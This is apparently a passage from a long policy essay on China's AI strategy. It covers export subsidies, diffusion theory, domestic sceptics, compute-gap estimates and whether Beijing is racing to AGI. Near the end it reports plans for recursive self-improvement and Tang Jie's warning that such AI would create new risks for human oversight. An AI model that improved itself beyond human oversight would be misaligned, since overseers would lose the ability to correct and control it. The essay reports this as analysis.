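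Di's call to sell AI abroad at a loss is a better test of his influence, because it went beyond the published programme. People close to the government describe China's exports differently. Xiao Qian, vice-dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, wrote in China Daily's *Beyond the AI race* (2026) that China's initiatives reflect a view of AI as a "global public good", in contrast to those who treat it as a strategic asset. In July 2026 Yuyuan Tantian (2026), a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, offered the motto "Benefit others in order to strengthen yourself", which it said had come up in conversations with people at ministries, research institutions and internet companies. The motto is compatible with Di's reasoning but contains nothing about subsidies or losses. A subsidy scheme built on Di's proposal would be much better evidence of his influence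 than a list of the people he meets.

### Strategists with other premises

Di argued in an April 2025 speech (*China's AI Moment*) that whoever holds the core of the world's manufacturing stands at the centre of the world stage. Manufacturing has historically moved elsewhere when costs rose, but he hoped that automated "dark factories" could keep it in China as wages went up. He called this contest zero-sum and thought it harder for China than resisting an America he saw as already in decline. He also believed that whoever leads in large models will shape the values of the people who use them, so he considered control of AI "a matter of survival for the Party and the nation".

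Zheng Yongnian, who heads an international affairs institute at the Chinese University of Hong Kong's Shenzhen campus, casts doubt on that last belief. In a September 2025 interview republished in Sinification's *Sinicising AI*, he said that DeepSeek produces knowledge the same way ChatGPT does, from sources dominated by Western social science. If he is right, a Chinese company could win the world market for models and still spread largely Western ideas.

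Liu Shaoshan, who directs the robotics-focused Embodied Intelligence Centre at an AI institute in Shenzhen and runs the robotics company PerceptIn, puts standards first. In *Going Global* in June 2025, he took the early internet as his model. The US Defense Department made the TCP/IP communication protocols compulsory on its network on 1 January 1983. It also paid universities and companies to write versions for the main types of computer, and let them give the code away. American engineers then led the bodies that set the later rules.

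Liu wants China to follow a similar sequence, attracting the first users with good technology, the next group with free code, the majority with standards, and the rest by sending Chinese experts to work abroad. He proposed bypassing the main international committee for AI standards because China led only one of its five working groups. Chinese developers would instead build their standards into free software, and anyone who used the software would adopt them. He suggested starting with AIRSHIP, an open robotics project he is involved in, which gives him a personal interest in the proposal.

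One of Liu's assessments was soon out of date. He wrote that Meta's LLaMA 2 models alone had more downloads and citations on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, than all Chinese open models combined. By March 2026, according to Luong, Alibaba's Qwen was the largest model family on the site, with more than 100,000 derivatives by other developers.

Huang Ping, an associate professor of public policy at the same Shenzhen campus as Zheng Yongnian, does not think China needs to win. In *China's AI Path and the Needham Question* (September 2025), he wrote that "not losing" would in substance be a victory. He considers China weak at going "from 0 to 1", making an original breakthrough, but strong at going "from 1 to 10", turning a breakthrough into something cheap and reliable. He attributes the weakness to a tradition of learning for practical use. That explanation is hard to test,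 but his advice does not depend on it. He also draws on two years of fieldwork in China's richest industrial regions, where researchers and companies rated Chinese technology far lower than the public did.

Of these writers, Huang departs furthest from the official line. Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 that China needed breakthroughs in basic theory, whereas Huang warns against spending too much on basic research, because foreign governments can block technologies but not scientific knowledge. He says the state should instead act as a customer, opening its hospitals, schools and power companies to AI products that still need testing, and should leave the choice of technology to the market. He opposes complete self-sufficiency, and says that Western countries and even some developing ones reject products because they are labelled "Chinese AI".

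In August 2026, Cai Cuihong, a specialist on the United States at Fudan University in Shanghai, assessed the competition in Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026). By then the Chinese company Moonshot had released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that alarmed Washington, although Moonshot acknowledged that the model lagged the strongest American ones. Cai sees the competition moving from scarcity to diffusion, where the best model still matters but so does how fast and how widely each country's AI spreads. Cai calls it "excessively binary" to contrast American frontier research with Chinese practical uses. Di's picture of immortals and craftsmen was a fair caricature of the two countries' priorities in 2025, but it no longer fits China because the country's five-year plan also mentions AGI.

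Cai Cuihong and Di disagree most about other countries. Di wants China to occupy their markets, while Cai Cuihong wants it to be one option among several, so that countries such as France and Japan depend less on any single supplier. Di treats the American sanctions as a mistake that strengthened China, but Cai Cuihong thinks American pressure could also entrench the technology gap if Chinese companies and local governments respond with duplicate projects and poor substitutes.

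### Does diffusion decide national power?

Nearly all these writers assume that a country gains more from using AI widely than from inventing it. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has done the most to develop that assumption into a theory, in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* and in testimony and interviews.

1. AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, which can raise productivity in almost every industry.
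2. The gains come only after a long period of diffusion, because businesses need complementary inventions and trained people. American productivity rose from electrification about four decades after the first dynamo.
3. Sustained growth in productivity determines a country's economic weight, and economic weight underlies its political and military influence.
4. The country that spreads the technology best therefore gains most, even if others invented it.

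Ding tested this on the first two industrial revolutions and on the competition between the United States and Japan in information technology. He said in a podcast interview, *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion?* (Kuo, 2025), that in each case several advanced countries were making breakthroughs, and the winner was the one that spread them best. Education mattered most because it gave many ordinary engineers the necessary skills. He contrasts this "diffusion marathon" with the "innovation sprint" that many American security officials imagine, in which the first country to build AGI gains a permanent lead. In *China vs. USA* (2026), a partial reprint of a January 2026 interview, he says the real test for a country is whether small firms in a place like the inland province of Qinghai can use what the best laboratories produce.

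Ding (2023), in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, told a US Senate committee that China had a "diffusion deficit", so his theory does not make him optimistic about the country. He sorted the indicators in the 2020 Global Innovation Index, a United Nations agency's ranking of countries, into measures of invention and measures of diffusion, then averaged each country's rank in each group.

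| Average world rank (lower is better) | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity to innovate | 13.8 | 11.9 |
| Capacity to diffuse | 47.2 | 26.9 |

Other figures supported the same conclusion. In 2018, American firms adopted cloud computing at more than twice the rate of Chinese firms. The United States had 159 universities that met a modest standard for teaching AI well, having at least one researcher with a paper at a leading AI conference, while China had only 29. China had spread mobile payments and high-speed rail very quickly, but Ding considered these exceptions.

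All these numbers describe China between 2017 and 2021, before ChatGPT, so they don't measure how widely Chinese firms use AI now. Another part of the testimony is also out of date. Ding repeated a judgement he had published with Helen Toner and Jenny Xiao, that China trailed in large language models by "years, not months". Luo put the American lead at roughly seven months in March 2026, and Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* estimates two to three months.

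Some analysts now think China is ahead in diffusion too. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) suggests that China may already lead by years in deployment, with AI in its factories, ports, power grids and hospitals. Hao Chen of Harvard and Meg Rithmire of Harvard Business School have studied how this happens. In the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen*, Chen describes a chain in which the central government sets targets, local governments pass them down, state investors fund companies, and large manufacturers agree to try the products. For example, the city of Liuzhou invested 200 million yuan in the robot maker UBTECH to bring it into the local car industry, according to a Harvard summary of the research.

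These examples do not fully answer Ding's doubt about China's capacity to diffuse AI. Ding is asking about small firms far from the coast, while the manufacturers that Chen names as customers for humanoid robots include BYD and CATL, which are among the most advanced in China. Ding's evidence is out of date, but settling the question would take current surveys of how much small Chinese companies use AI and whether it makes them more productive.

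The theory has its own limits. It rests on a few historical cases, and Ding acknowledges that countries good at inventing are often good at spreading inventions too. He also told the senators that his argument has less bearing on military power. If AI systems come to do much of the research that produces better AI, a small early lead could grow in a way that a lead in electric motors never did, making the history of electricity a poor guide. Chen takes a middle position, arguing that frontier models may be the most important input but do not spread through factories by themselves. Humanoid robots, for example, still need models that can judge distance and movement as well as handle text.

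Ding's argument also supports only half of Di's strategy. It concerns how a technology spreads through a country's own economy, so it gives China a reason to pursue AI Plus at home. It does not follow that China gains power when a hospital abroad uses a Chinese model. On Ding's theory, the main benefit of the hospital's higher productivity goes to the country where the hospital is.

### Do cheap exports create lasting influence?

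Di's claim about foreign markets therefore needs separate evidence. He was right that cheap Chinese models would spread. Qwen has succeeded on Hugging Face, and Asia Society reports that Chinese companies made four of the six most-used models in April 2026 on OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models. Luong sees a feedback loop in which wide adoption leads developers to improve the models, which attracts more users.

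Users who choose a model for its low price can switch when a cheaper one appears. Asia Society adds that models are fast becoming interchangeable, and that the most popular model on Cursor, a programming tool, changed almost every month in 2025. A model's large share of use in one month may be a poor guide to its share over the next year.

Open models also fit badly with Di's theory of victory. He wants data and cash flow from billions of foreign users, but a company in Kenya that downloads a Chinese model and runs it on its own servers need not pay China or send it any data. When developers publish their improvements, American companies can use them too. Di could reply that the free models attract customers to paid services and machines, and his list of exports includes cars, household robots and surgical systems. These products make customers more dependent on the seller, because they keep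 needing parts, repairs and updates.

Liu answers that standards outlast products, but his precedent, TCP/IP, is weaker than it looks. TCP/IP lasted partly because computers on a network have to use the same protocol to communicate, whereas someone who asks a language model to summarise a contract doesn't need to use the same model as everyone else. The comparison works better for robots and industrial equipment, where machines from different makers must work together.

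A lack of political trust may also limit exports. Guancha.cn quotes Cai Cuihong as saying that overseas users consider data security and intellectual property as well as performance, and that Washington could raise the cost of using Chinese models without formally banning them. Selling below cost could make this worse. Chen thinks robots may follow the path of electric cars and solar panels, with falling prices and then an export surge that provokes trade disputes. China would gain market share, but some governments that Di hopes to win over would want to protect their own factories.

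### The economic and technical doubters

Many Chinese critics dispute China's approach to AI more than the technology's importance. *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (Fu, 2025) collected their statements in November 2025, mostly from Chinese media of the previous year. It also includes warnings of catastrophe from scientists, but the economists and engineers worry about money, jobs and exaggeration.

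Their most visible worry is waste. Tan Tieniu, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the annual political meetings in 2025 that provinces and cities did not all need to build the same things. He warned that a blind rush into AI could end in overcapacity and "a tangle of bad debts". In August 2025 Pan Helin, an economist on an expert committee under MIIT, said that local governments risked the same result by backing new industries indiscriminately with tax breaks and investment. Such waste had already occurred by 2024, when Data Center Knowledge's *China’s Hectic AI Rollout Has Left Data Centers Idling* reported that Chinese operators had overestimated demand and lacked the skills for complex AI work. China planned 50 AI computing centres by 2025, and by one estimate 70 new ones were already under construction.

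Xi made a similar complaint at the Central Urban Work Conference in July 2025. He said that officials proposing projects always name AI, computing power and new energy vehicles, and he asked whether every province should build up the same industries. The following month, Zhang Kailin of the NDRC promised to "resolutely avoid disorderly competition" in AI (Fortune, 2025). Tan complained before Xi did, but Xi did not necessarily get the idea from him, since China had already seen similar overbuilding in solar panels and electric cars.

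Warnings about duplication continued in 2026 despite that year's progress. Xi criticised local imitation in January, and in August Cai Cuihong listed duplicate construction and mismatched supply among China's weaknesses. Better models may bring some idle data centres into use, but they do not stop thirty provinces from backing the same industry.

Huang, on the other side, wants local governments to have more freedom, and quotes the founder of BYD, who said that without the city of Shenzhen there would be no BYD. He concedes that unrestrained local officials can be corrupt, but says that officials under tight control do nothing, which he considers worse. The solar panel and electric car industries suggest that both sides have a point, because local competition wasted a great deal of money but also produced companies that lead the world.

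Claims that AI is overhyped have held up less well. In a text dated 11 December, presumably of 2024, Mei Hong of Peking University, a former president of the China Computer Federation, complained that people generalise from isolated successes without regard to context. In April 2025 Sun Weimin, chief engineer of the CAC, said that large models were still far from being real production tools. That is no longer true of the best models. Mei's complaint still holds in a narrower form, because a model that does well in one factory may still fail in another. In August 2026 Cai Cuihong said that Chinese industry, medicine and finance had still not moved from AI that works to AI that is stable and reliable.

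Robin Li, the head of the technology company Baidu, said in November 2023 that continuing to develop new foundation models, the large general models on which others build applications, was a "tremendous waste of social resources". Baidu already had one, so it stood to gain if other companies stopped. DeepSeek and Moonshot went ahead with theirs, and they are now among the main reasons foreigners take Chinese AI seriously. Fu describes scepticism about large models as the prevailing consensus among Chinese experts, but the survey he cites dates from March 2023, which he notes was before China's first chatbot, so it cannot show what they think now.

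The sceptics and Di agree about jobs. Cai Fang, a labour economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, said in May 2025 that technological progress has no "trickle down effect" on employment, and pointed to the workers whom industrial robots had displaced. The next month Huang Yiping, who heads Peking University's National School of Development, worried about factories that need hardly any workers. Neither man's remark depends on how good language models are, so the progress of 2026 has made the concern more pressing but has not proved either man right. Chen says that nobody yet has credible estimates of how many jobs AI creates and destroys, in China or elsewhere. The lack of estimates weakens Di's confident prediction and official optimism equally.

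Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia also quotes Chen on the near silence about job losses in the AI Plus documents and among local officials, at a time when urban youth unemployment is 13 to 20%. Chen attributes this to politics. The cities that lead in AI rely on migrant workers, many of whom lack local household registration (*hukou*), which determines access to public services, so officials there have little formal responsibility for migrants who lose their jobs. Fu adds that Xi has criticised Western-style welfare for making people lazy, which would make a large safety net for displaced workers harder to propose.

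The last doubt, whether AI is raising productivity, is central to the case for AI as a source of national power. In July 2025 Wu Xiaoying, an economist at Peking University, described AI as a new example of the Solow paradox, named after the American economist Robert Solow, who remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Wu argued that China was investing heavily in AI but that productivity across the economy had not improved to match. That September the Tencent Research Institute made the related point that much of the growth people credited to AI came from spending on it.

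Wu's claim concerns the economy rather than the technology, so better models do not refute it. Nor does the claim refute the optimists. On Jeffrey Ding's account, history should lead people to expect a long delay before a general-purpose technology affects productivity. But a delay and a disappointment look the same for years, and a government that expects the gains by 2035 may spend a great deal before it can tell them apart.

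Di Guo and Chenggang Xu think waiting will not help. *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution* (Guo and Xu, January 2026) argues that weak demand, overcapacity and falling prices feed one another in China, and that a country caught in this cycle cannot lead an industrial revolution. Xu, who works at Stanford University and can write more freely than colleagues in Beijing, said in 2024 that AI would do little for growth without reforms to revive property and consumption. AI that makes factories more productive gives China more goods to sell, but Chinese households are not buying enough of what the factories already make. Di proposes selling to the rest of the world, which works only as long as other governments let the goods in.

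## Is China trying to reach AGI first?

If China's leaders believed that the first country to build AGI would gain a permanent lead, their adoption targets would matter less than the work of a few laboratories. Foreign analysts disagree about what the leaders believe, partly because the analysts use the word "race" to mean different things.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines a state as racing if its main reason for what it does in frontier AI is to reach AGI before anyone else. Such a state would avoid rules that slow its own developers and would try to slow its competitors. The case for racing depends on several beliefs, including that AGI is feasible soon and that it would let its owner dominate other countries. Under this strict definition, a government can want AGI and fund research on it without racing.

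### Three readings

In an October 2025 article for the Jamestown Foundation, Matthew Johnson argues that AGI moved from a distant research goal in 2017 to an explicit policy goal by 2025. Local governments acted first, and in May 2023 the city of Beijing published measures to pool computing power from several clouds, fund research on large models, and explore "new paths" to AGI through robots and brain-inspired systems. Anhui province adopted a three-year plan, and in April 2025 Shanghai issued a notice that divided the field into embodied, scientific, spatial, group and brain-inspired intelligence. Johnson concludes that AI Plus, the national programme of August 2025, made "applied AGI" a benchmark of modernisation.

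Johnson thinks China's leaders expect the pursuit of AGI and the adoption of AI to help each other, with adoption bringing growth and legitimacy while breakthroughs end China's dependence on foreign technology. He doesn't claim that Beijing has chosen AGI over adoption.

Johnson's evidence of local interest in AGI is good, but his step from there to national policy is weaker. Gong Ke, who directs an institute for AI development strategy at Nankai University, told a panel in January 2026 that the AI Plus document does not mention AGI. According to the transcript in Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy*, Gong said the government understood AGI's importance but had chosen to stress adoption. Johnson links the document to AGI by counting the agents and foundation models in it as steps towards AGI. He also treats a remark by Alibaba's chief executive as a sign of what the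 Party-state thinks, but one businessman's remark is weak evidence of that.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge and the independent researcher Kristy Loke reached the opposite conclusion a month earlier, in The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*. They wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent and regarded existing models as a promising but probably inadequate step towards it. The top leaders had not made AGI a national priority, they wrote, and the money was going into AI adoption, with no sign of a Chinese crash programme like the Manhattan Project.

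Their claims about the advisers are hard to check because they don't name any of them. Their description of the leaders' priorities also predates the five-year plan of March 2026, which does mention AGI. But after the plan, in September, VandeHei (2026) gave a similar reading in *Inside China's mind on AI*, describing Chinese officials as focused on domestic use that they can monitor and steer.

After the plan came out, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab described Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled" in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* ("pilled" is slang for converted). Qian says the push comes from scientists and companies, who describe their AGI research in the language of official programmes to win support for it. In this account, many of them also expect to reach AGI by a slower route than the Americans, through robots that learn from the physical world.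 Qian therefore thinks foreigners may wrongly expect a future Chinese race to look like Silicon Valley's, and may overlook similar work in China because the people doing it call it something else.

### One Chinese term for two ideas

The term 通用人工智能 can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, because its first two characters mean "general" or "in common use" and the other four mean "artificial intelligence". Always translating it as "AGI" will make Chinese policy sound more ambitious than policymakers may have intended, but never doing so may hide a real change in policy.

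The 2017 plan includes a line about "data-driven" mathematical models and theory for 通用人工智能. Johnson takes it as proof that general intelligence was a research target from the start, whereas Qian thinks readers could safely take the term to mean general-purpose AI in 2017. Johnson's article is not quite consistent, since he quotes the term from the plan but later says that policy in 2017 and 2018 did not mention it.

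The Politburo used the term 通用人工智能 in April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, when it called for attention to the technology's development and an "innovation ecosystem" around it. In early 2025, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, discussed this in a staged debate between a "believer" and a "skeptic" over whether China is racing to AGI. The skeptic points to a *People's Daily* article, published a couple of months after the meeting, which contrasted 通用人工智能 with specialised AI and described it as being in its "early stages". The article was about systems that can do several tasks, not systems that outthink people. The industry ministry also made 通用人工智能 a focus of a funding round, listing it alongside the metaverse and brain-computer interfaces.

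Later industrial writing fits the looser meaning even better. In June 2024 中国电子报 (2024), an electronics-industry newspaper, reported that AI had already entered the stage of 通用人工智能 "represented by large models". Translating the term as AGI would turn this into a startling claim that AGI had already arrived. In April 2025 the state think tank CCID (2025) used the market for large language models to show the size of the 通用人工智能 industry.

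The five-year plan is harder to read this way. In Qian's translation, the plan encourages work on multimodal AI (which handles images and sound as well as text), agents, embodied AI and swarm intelligence, and calls for exploring pathways to 通用人工智能. The next sentence promotes general-purpose large models (通用大模型) and industry-specific models. The drafters seem to have used 通用人工智能 for something that does not exist yet, because if it just meant large models, they would have listed the same thing twice, once to explore and once to deploy.

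This rules out "large models" as a translation, but the drafters could have meant any system more general than current ones, not necessarily human-level intelligence. "Explore" isn't a strong verb in a plan that gives other goals numbers and dates, and Qian also notes that AGI is missing from the plan's executive summary. The wording does show that the idea has reached the country's highest-ranking plan, though as a subject for research.

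Some Chinese experts avoid the ambiguity by using other terms. Gao Wen wrote in the *People's Daily* in February 2025 that the world was moving from "weak AI to strong AI", and he called AI a commanding height in great-power competition. This language is much closer to how American laboratories talk. It is one scientist's opinion, but China's leaders have listened to him, including when he lectured the Politburo on AI in 2018.

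### The state-backed institutes

Three research institutes with state support have AGI as an aim, and their directors put unusual weight on the physical world.

The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) has the ambiguous term in its name. Its director, the computer vision specialist Zhu Songchun, returned from the University of California, Los Angeles, in September 2020 to found it with backing from the city and two ministries. According to BIGAI's July 2026 brochure, he set up special AGI classes at Peking and Tsinghua universities in 2021, and the institute and Peking University founded a national key laboratory in 2023. Zhu thinks human intelligence is evident in abilities such as emotion and language, and he wants machines to acquire values from human examples. In 2024 the institute presented Tong Tong, a virtual little girl that it calls the world's first "general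 intelligent person", and the city mentioned her in its annual work report. Nobody abroad concluded that China had built AGI, so readers would be unwise to take the institute's terms at face value elsewhere.

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) is closer to mainstream research on large models. It predicted that world models, which forecast how surroundings will respond to an action, would become the main path to AGI in 2026. Its director, Wang Zhongyuan, believes the key ability for AGI is a robot's interaction with people in the real world. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, places physical interaction at the last stage. Since 2024, he has argued for combining general and specialist abilities in one system.

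Qian sees these scientists' ideas reflected in the five-year plan, and says the sentence on general and industry-specific models "exactly mirrored" Zhou's idea. The match is not exact, because Zhou wants to fuse the two kinds of ability, while the plan has two kinds of model advancing in parallel. Industry ministry officials had also used nearly the same wording in June 2025 for a practical purpose, bringing large models into factories.

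Qian's better example is Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo in April 2025 and defines AGI as machines that perceive, act in and adapt to the physical and social world. Eleven months later, the plan included embodied AI alongside AGI. But Qian acknowledges that China's shrinking workforce gave the leaders another reason to want robots.

### What the company heads say they want

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said that "our destination is AGI". In 2025 he named mathematics and code, multimodality, and natural language as three bets on how to get there, none of which requires a robot. At the time of ChinaTalk's debate, DeepSeek's parent company, the investment firm High-Flyer, provided all its funding, so Liang had less reason than most founders to exaggerate to raise money.

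Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, has the most detailed programme. In July 2026 its founder, Tang Jie, sent employees a letter about a two-year plan called "Touch High". 字母榜's *中国最像Anthropic的公司，要移走“三座大山”* (2026) lists the plan's four parts as long tasks, autonomous systems of agents, "full self-training" and safety. Days earlier the company had sold new shares for HK$31.4 billion (about $4 billion), which it said it would spend by the end of 2027. Fortune (2026) reports that Z.ai had revenue of $104.8 million in 2025 and lost about $680 million, so the share sale raised nearly forty times its annual revenue. A company with those finances needs investors to believe in something far beyond its present business, but Z.ai is also spending as though it believes in AGI.

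Wu Yongming, the chief executive of Alibaba, said in September 2025 that AGI was a certainty and that the final goal was artificial superintelligence (ASI), or AI far beyond human ability. Earlier that year he had given a commercial reason for wanting AGI, which did not involve national rank. He said that wages make up half of the world's economic output, so a system able to do most human work would create the world's largest industry.

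MiniMax's message about AI depends on who is talking. Its chief executive, Yan Junjie, has likened pursuing AGI to the Long March, the Communist army's retreat across China in the 1930s, and considers AGI inherently multimodal. Huang Xiaozhen, who runs its sales to businesses, told China Daily that AI would become basic infrastructure "like water, electricity or coal" (Xu (2026), in *AI push moves innovation into everyday life*). Qian reports that other Chinese companies regard MiniMax as purely commercial.

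Several large companies are openly unconvinced about AGI. Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, says China focuses on using AI for practical development, and contrasts that with an American interest in philosophical questions about superhuman existence. Dowson Tong of Tencent told the Davos panel that people imagine AGI as one big system, but that different models serve different purposes. Huawei sells chips and Tencent sells cloud services, so both earn money if many customers use many models.

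### Robots or software?

The American laboratories' main theory of how to reach AGI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. Coding agents write the software for a new model and run experiments on it, automatic tests score the results, and the successful changes go into the next model, which does the next round of research better and faster. Because all of this happens inside computers, a round can be quick, and the scarce input is compute.

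Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Z.ai, has described a loop that includes a body. An example is a robot that has to lift a wet glass.

1. A multimodal model recognises the glass and notices that it is wet.
2. A world model predicts what will happen at different strengths of grip.
3. The robot tries one of them.
4. The glass slips, and the result comes back as a signal that the prediction or the grip was wrong.
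5. The system adjusts the model, and the robot tries again.

Wu argues that AI cannot improve itself from a fixed stock of data, however large, because such data contains only what people have already expressed. A robot produces new information with every attempt. This is a fair point about text collected from the internet, but it is weaker against the software loop, where programs that run or crash also produce new information, and much faster than a robot handling objects. Physical experience provides more information about touch, weight and movement. The main disagreement between the two routes, still unresolved, is whether a machine needs that information to do research or run a company.

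China has started to assemble the parts of the loop that Wu describes, but no Chinese company has completed it yet. Alibaba and Ant Group have released models meant to control robots, and local governments have paid for training camps where hundreds of robots practise tasks, partly under human remote control. CAICT, the industry ministry's research academy, wrote in its January 2026 annual industry report of models that improve through contact with reality and of embodied AI leaving the "world of bits".

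Qian suspects that China's shortage of chips has shaped the theory that AGI needs robots. The shortage is a central problem if software is the decisive route, but if AGI needs robots, China's factories become an advantage and the slower pace gives its chip industry time to catch up. Qian says the Americans, who have many chips and less manufacturing, have likewise settled on the route that suits them. A convenient theory may still be true, but the evidence that the Chinese believe this one would be stronger if their laboratories kept to the embodied route when they had a choice.

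They have not kept to it very strictly. Even before the five-year plan, the state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute reported a system that found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days, and MiniMax said AI was writing 80% of its new code. Qian used these cases to argue that Chinese laboratories were pursuing self-improvement without using the term. Since then they have started using it:

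- In March 2026 Luo Fuli, who leads model development at Xiaomi, told officials and investors at the state-backed Zhongguancun Forum that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend of the coming year, according to Chow (2026), in *China races against US for AI’s holy grail*.
- In September, 35 Chinese researchers published a five-level path to self-improvement, which The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) summarises. CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (2026) gives its title as "The Last AI Built by Humans" and says that the group came from leading universities and technology companies.
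- By early November Tang was calling recursive self-improvement a critical pathway to AGI, and warning that it would create new risks for human oversight (Li (2026), in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*).

At the end of 2026, Chinese laboratories appear to be pursuing both software and robots. The contrast between American software and Chinese robots reasonably summarized how people talked early in the year, but it is now too simple. In *Trump on superintelligence*, the blogger jacquesthibs (2026) has the impression that Chinese companies have come to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence, though Wu's stated goal is an exception.

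### Do the resources match the words?

The state's early spending was small. ChinaTalk's skeptic puts the "megaproject" that followed the 2017 plan at $300 million, spread over dozens of research projects. The data centres in the industry ministry's later funding round were to have 1,024 chips each by 2025, when American companies were building clusters of 100,000.

The sums have grown since. In January 2025 the Bank of China promised 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) over five years, at an event attended by officials from the main ministries and the heads of Z.ai and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. That comes to $28 billion a year in loans, equity, bonds, insurance and leasing, spread across areas that include chips, robots and new materials. State banks also tend to prefer safe borrowers, and companies trying to build AGI are rarely safe borrowers.

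Alibaba made the largest private commitment of that period, 380 billion yuan ($52.4 billion) over three years for cloud and AI infrastructure. That is about $17.5 billion a year, whereas Amazon alone invested $77.8 billion in 2024. These comparisons are more than a year and a half old, and Z.ai's share sale shows that Chinese investors have become more generous.

Compute is a better measure than money because it is harder to relabel. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the capacity of one of China's largest AI sites. They counted the cooling units visible in satellite images of Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia, calculated how much heat the units could remove, and inferred that four buildings had 286 megawatts of power for computing. They then used estimates of Huawei's chip sales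 to work out which chips the buildings held. They estimated that by November 2026 about 113,000 Huawei chips were running there, equivalent to about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, a common yardstick.

That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The estimate is rough, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or about 3 to 12% of Colossus 2. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028. They searched widely for bigger Chinese sites and found only two that were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

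Other estimates of the compute gap are lower or higher depending on what they compare.

| Comparison | American advantage | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Total compute produced by Nvidia and by Huawei | about 25 to 1 | Somala and Bye, September 2026 |
| Colossus 2 and Horinger | about 14 to 1 | Cottier and Bye, November 2026 |
| All AI compute in each country | about 9 to 1 | Parrack, October 2026 |
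| All AI compute in each country | about 7 to 1 | Dan Wang, November 2026 |
| All AI compute in each country | 5 to 1 | Luo Zhiheng, March 2026 |

*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) compares two chip companies, but Nvidia sells to the whole world and China also has other suppliers. The national figures from *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), from Wang in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* and from the economist Luo are more relevant to a race between countries, though they may still miss some of what Chinese companies can use. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that Chinese developers still train their frontier models largely on advanced foreign chips, which they access through partners abroad.

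The gap between the models is much smaller. In November 2026 Wang put the American lead at six to nine months, and *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that it could reach nine. Luo and Asia Society had put it at two to seven months. These estimates weren't all made the same way, so they don't prove that the gap widened during the year. Tang said in January that it "may not have narrowed", according to Geopolitechs' *A Conversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*.

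Chinese companies stay this close partly by using less compute for each result. Moonshot's president, Zhang Yutong, said at Davos that her company had built comparable models with 1% of the leading laboratories' resources. It is also cheaper to follow than to lead, and American officials accuse some Chinese companies of copying. None of these advantages would obviously help a follower reach AGI first.

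China could be trying to reach AGI first even though it is behind. ChinaTalk's believer argues that Chinese companies would build giant clusters if American export controls let them buy the chips. The skeptic replies that China had enough chips for several such clusters in 2024 but scattered them among small, half-used sites. Epoch AI's figures support the skeptic's point about scattering. Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026, and Horinger had used 11% of them by August. On the same conversion, all of them would equal about 690,000 H100s, or roughly 60% of Colossus 2. Putting them all in one cluster would have left none for other customers, and Huawei's chips are harder to use for training than Nvidia's. A government in a race might still have gathered at least part of the supply.

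### What each reading predicts

All three readings are consistent with heavy spending on AI, rapid adoption and ambitious founders, so more news of that kind will not help to choose between them. Johnson's is the hardest to test, because he counts both adoption and frontier research as evidence for it. But he does make one usable forecast, that the state will set more prescriptive targets for compute, model capability and the deployment of agents.

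| What to watch | AGI is a state goal (Johnson) | Adoption comes first (Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke) | Curious state, slower route (Qian) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of scarce chips | The state reserves a large share for a few frontier developers | Chips stay spread among cities and industries | Chips stay spread, with growing demand from robotics |
| Official targets | Dated goals for what models can do | Dated goals for how many people and firms use AI | Goals for robots and world models, while AGI remains something to "explore" |
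| Rules on new models | Exemptions or faster approval for frontier developers | Approval continues even when it delays a release | Approval continues, and laboratories present AGI work as AI Plus |
| A sudden supply of better chips | Larger training runs come first | Cheaper services for more users come first | Robot research continues alongside larger training runs |

So far the state's behaviour fits the second column best. Its firmest numerical targets are the adoption rates in AI Plus, and in 2023 it made Baidu wait months for a licence to release its chatbot to the public. Ding Xuexiang, who runs the Party's science commission, has said China "will not blindly follow trends or engage in unrestrained international competition". That could be diplomacy, but the spending is consistent with it. The public evidence shows several Chinese companies spending growing amounts of money to try to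 reach AGI, but it does not show the state racing to AGI by the strict definition.

China could be pursuing AGI in secret, as the United States pursued the atomic bomb in the Manhattan Project. A secret programme would still need a great deal of electricity and cooling, which satellites can see, although computers rented abroad would be much harder to spot. ChinaTalk suggests watching for a sharp concentration of resources together with a new tone in public statements.

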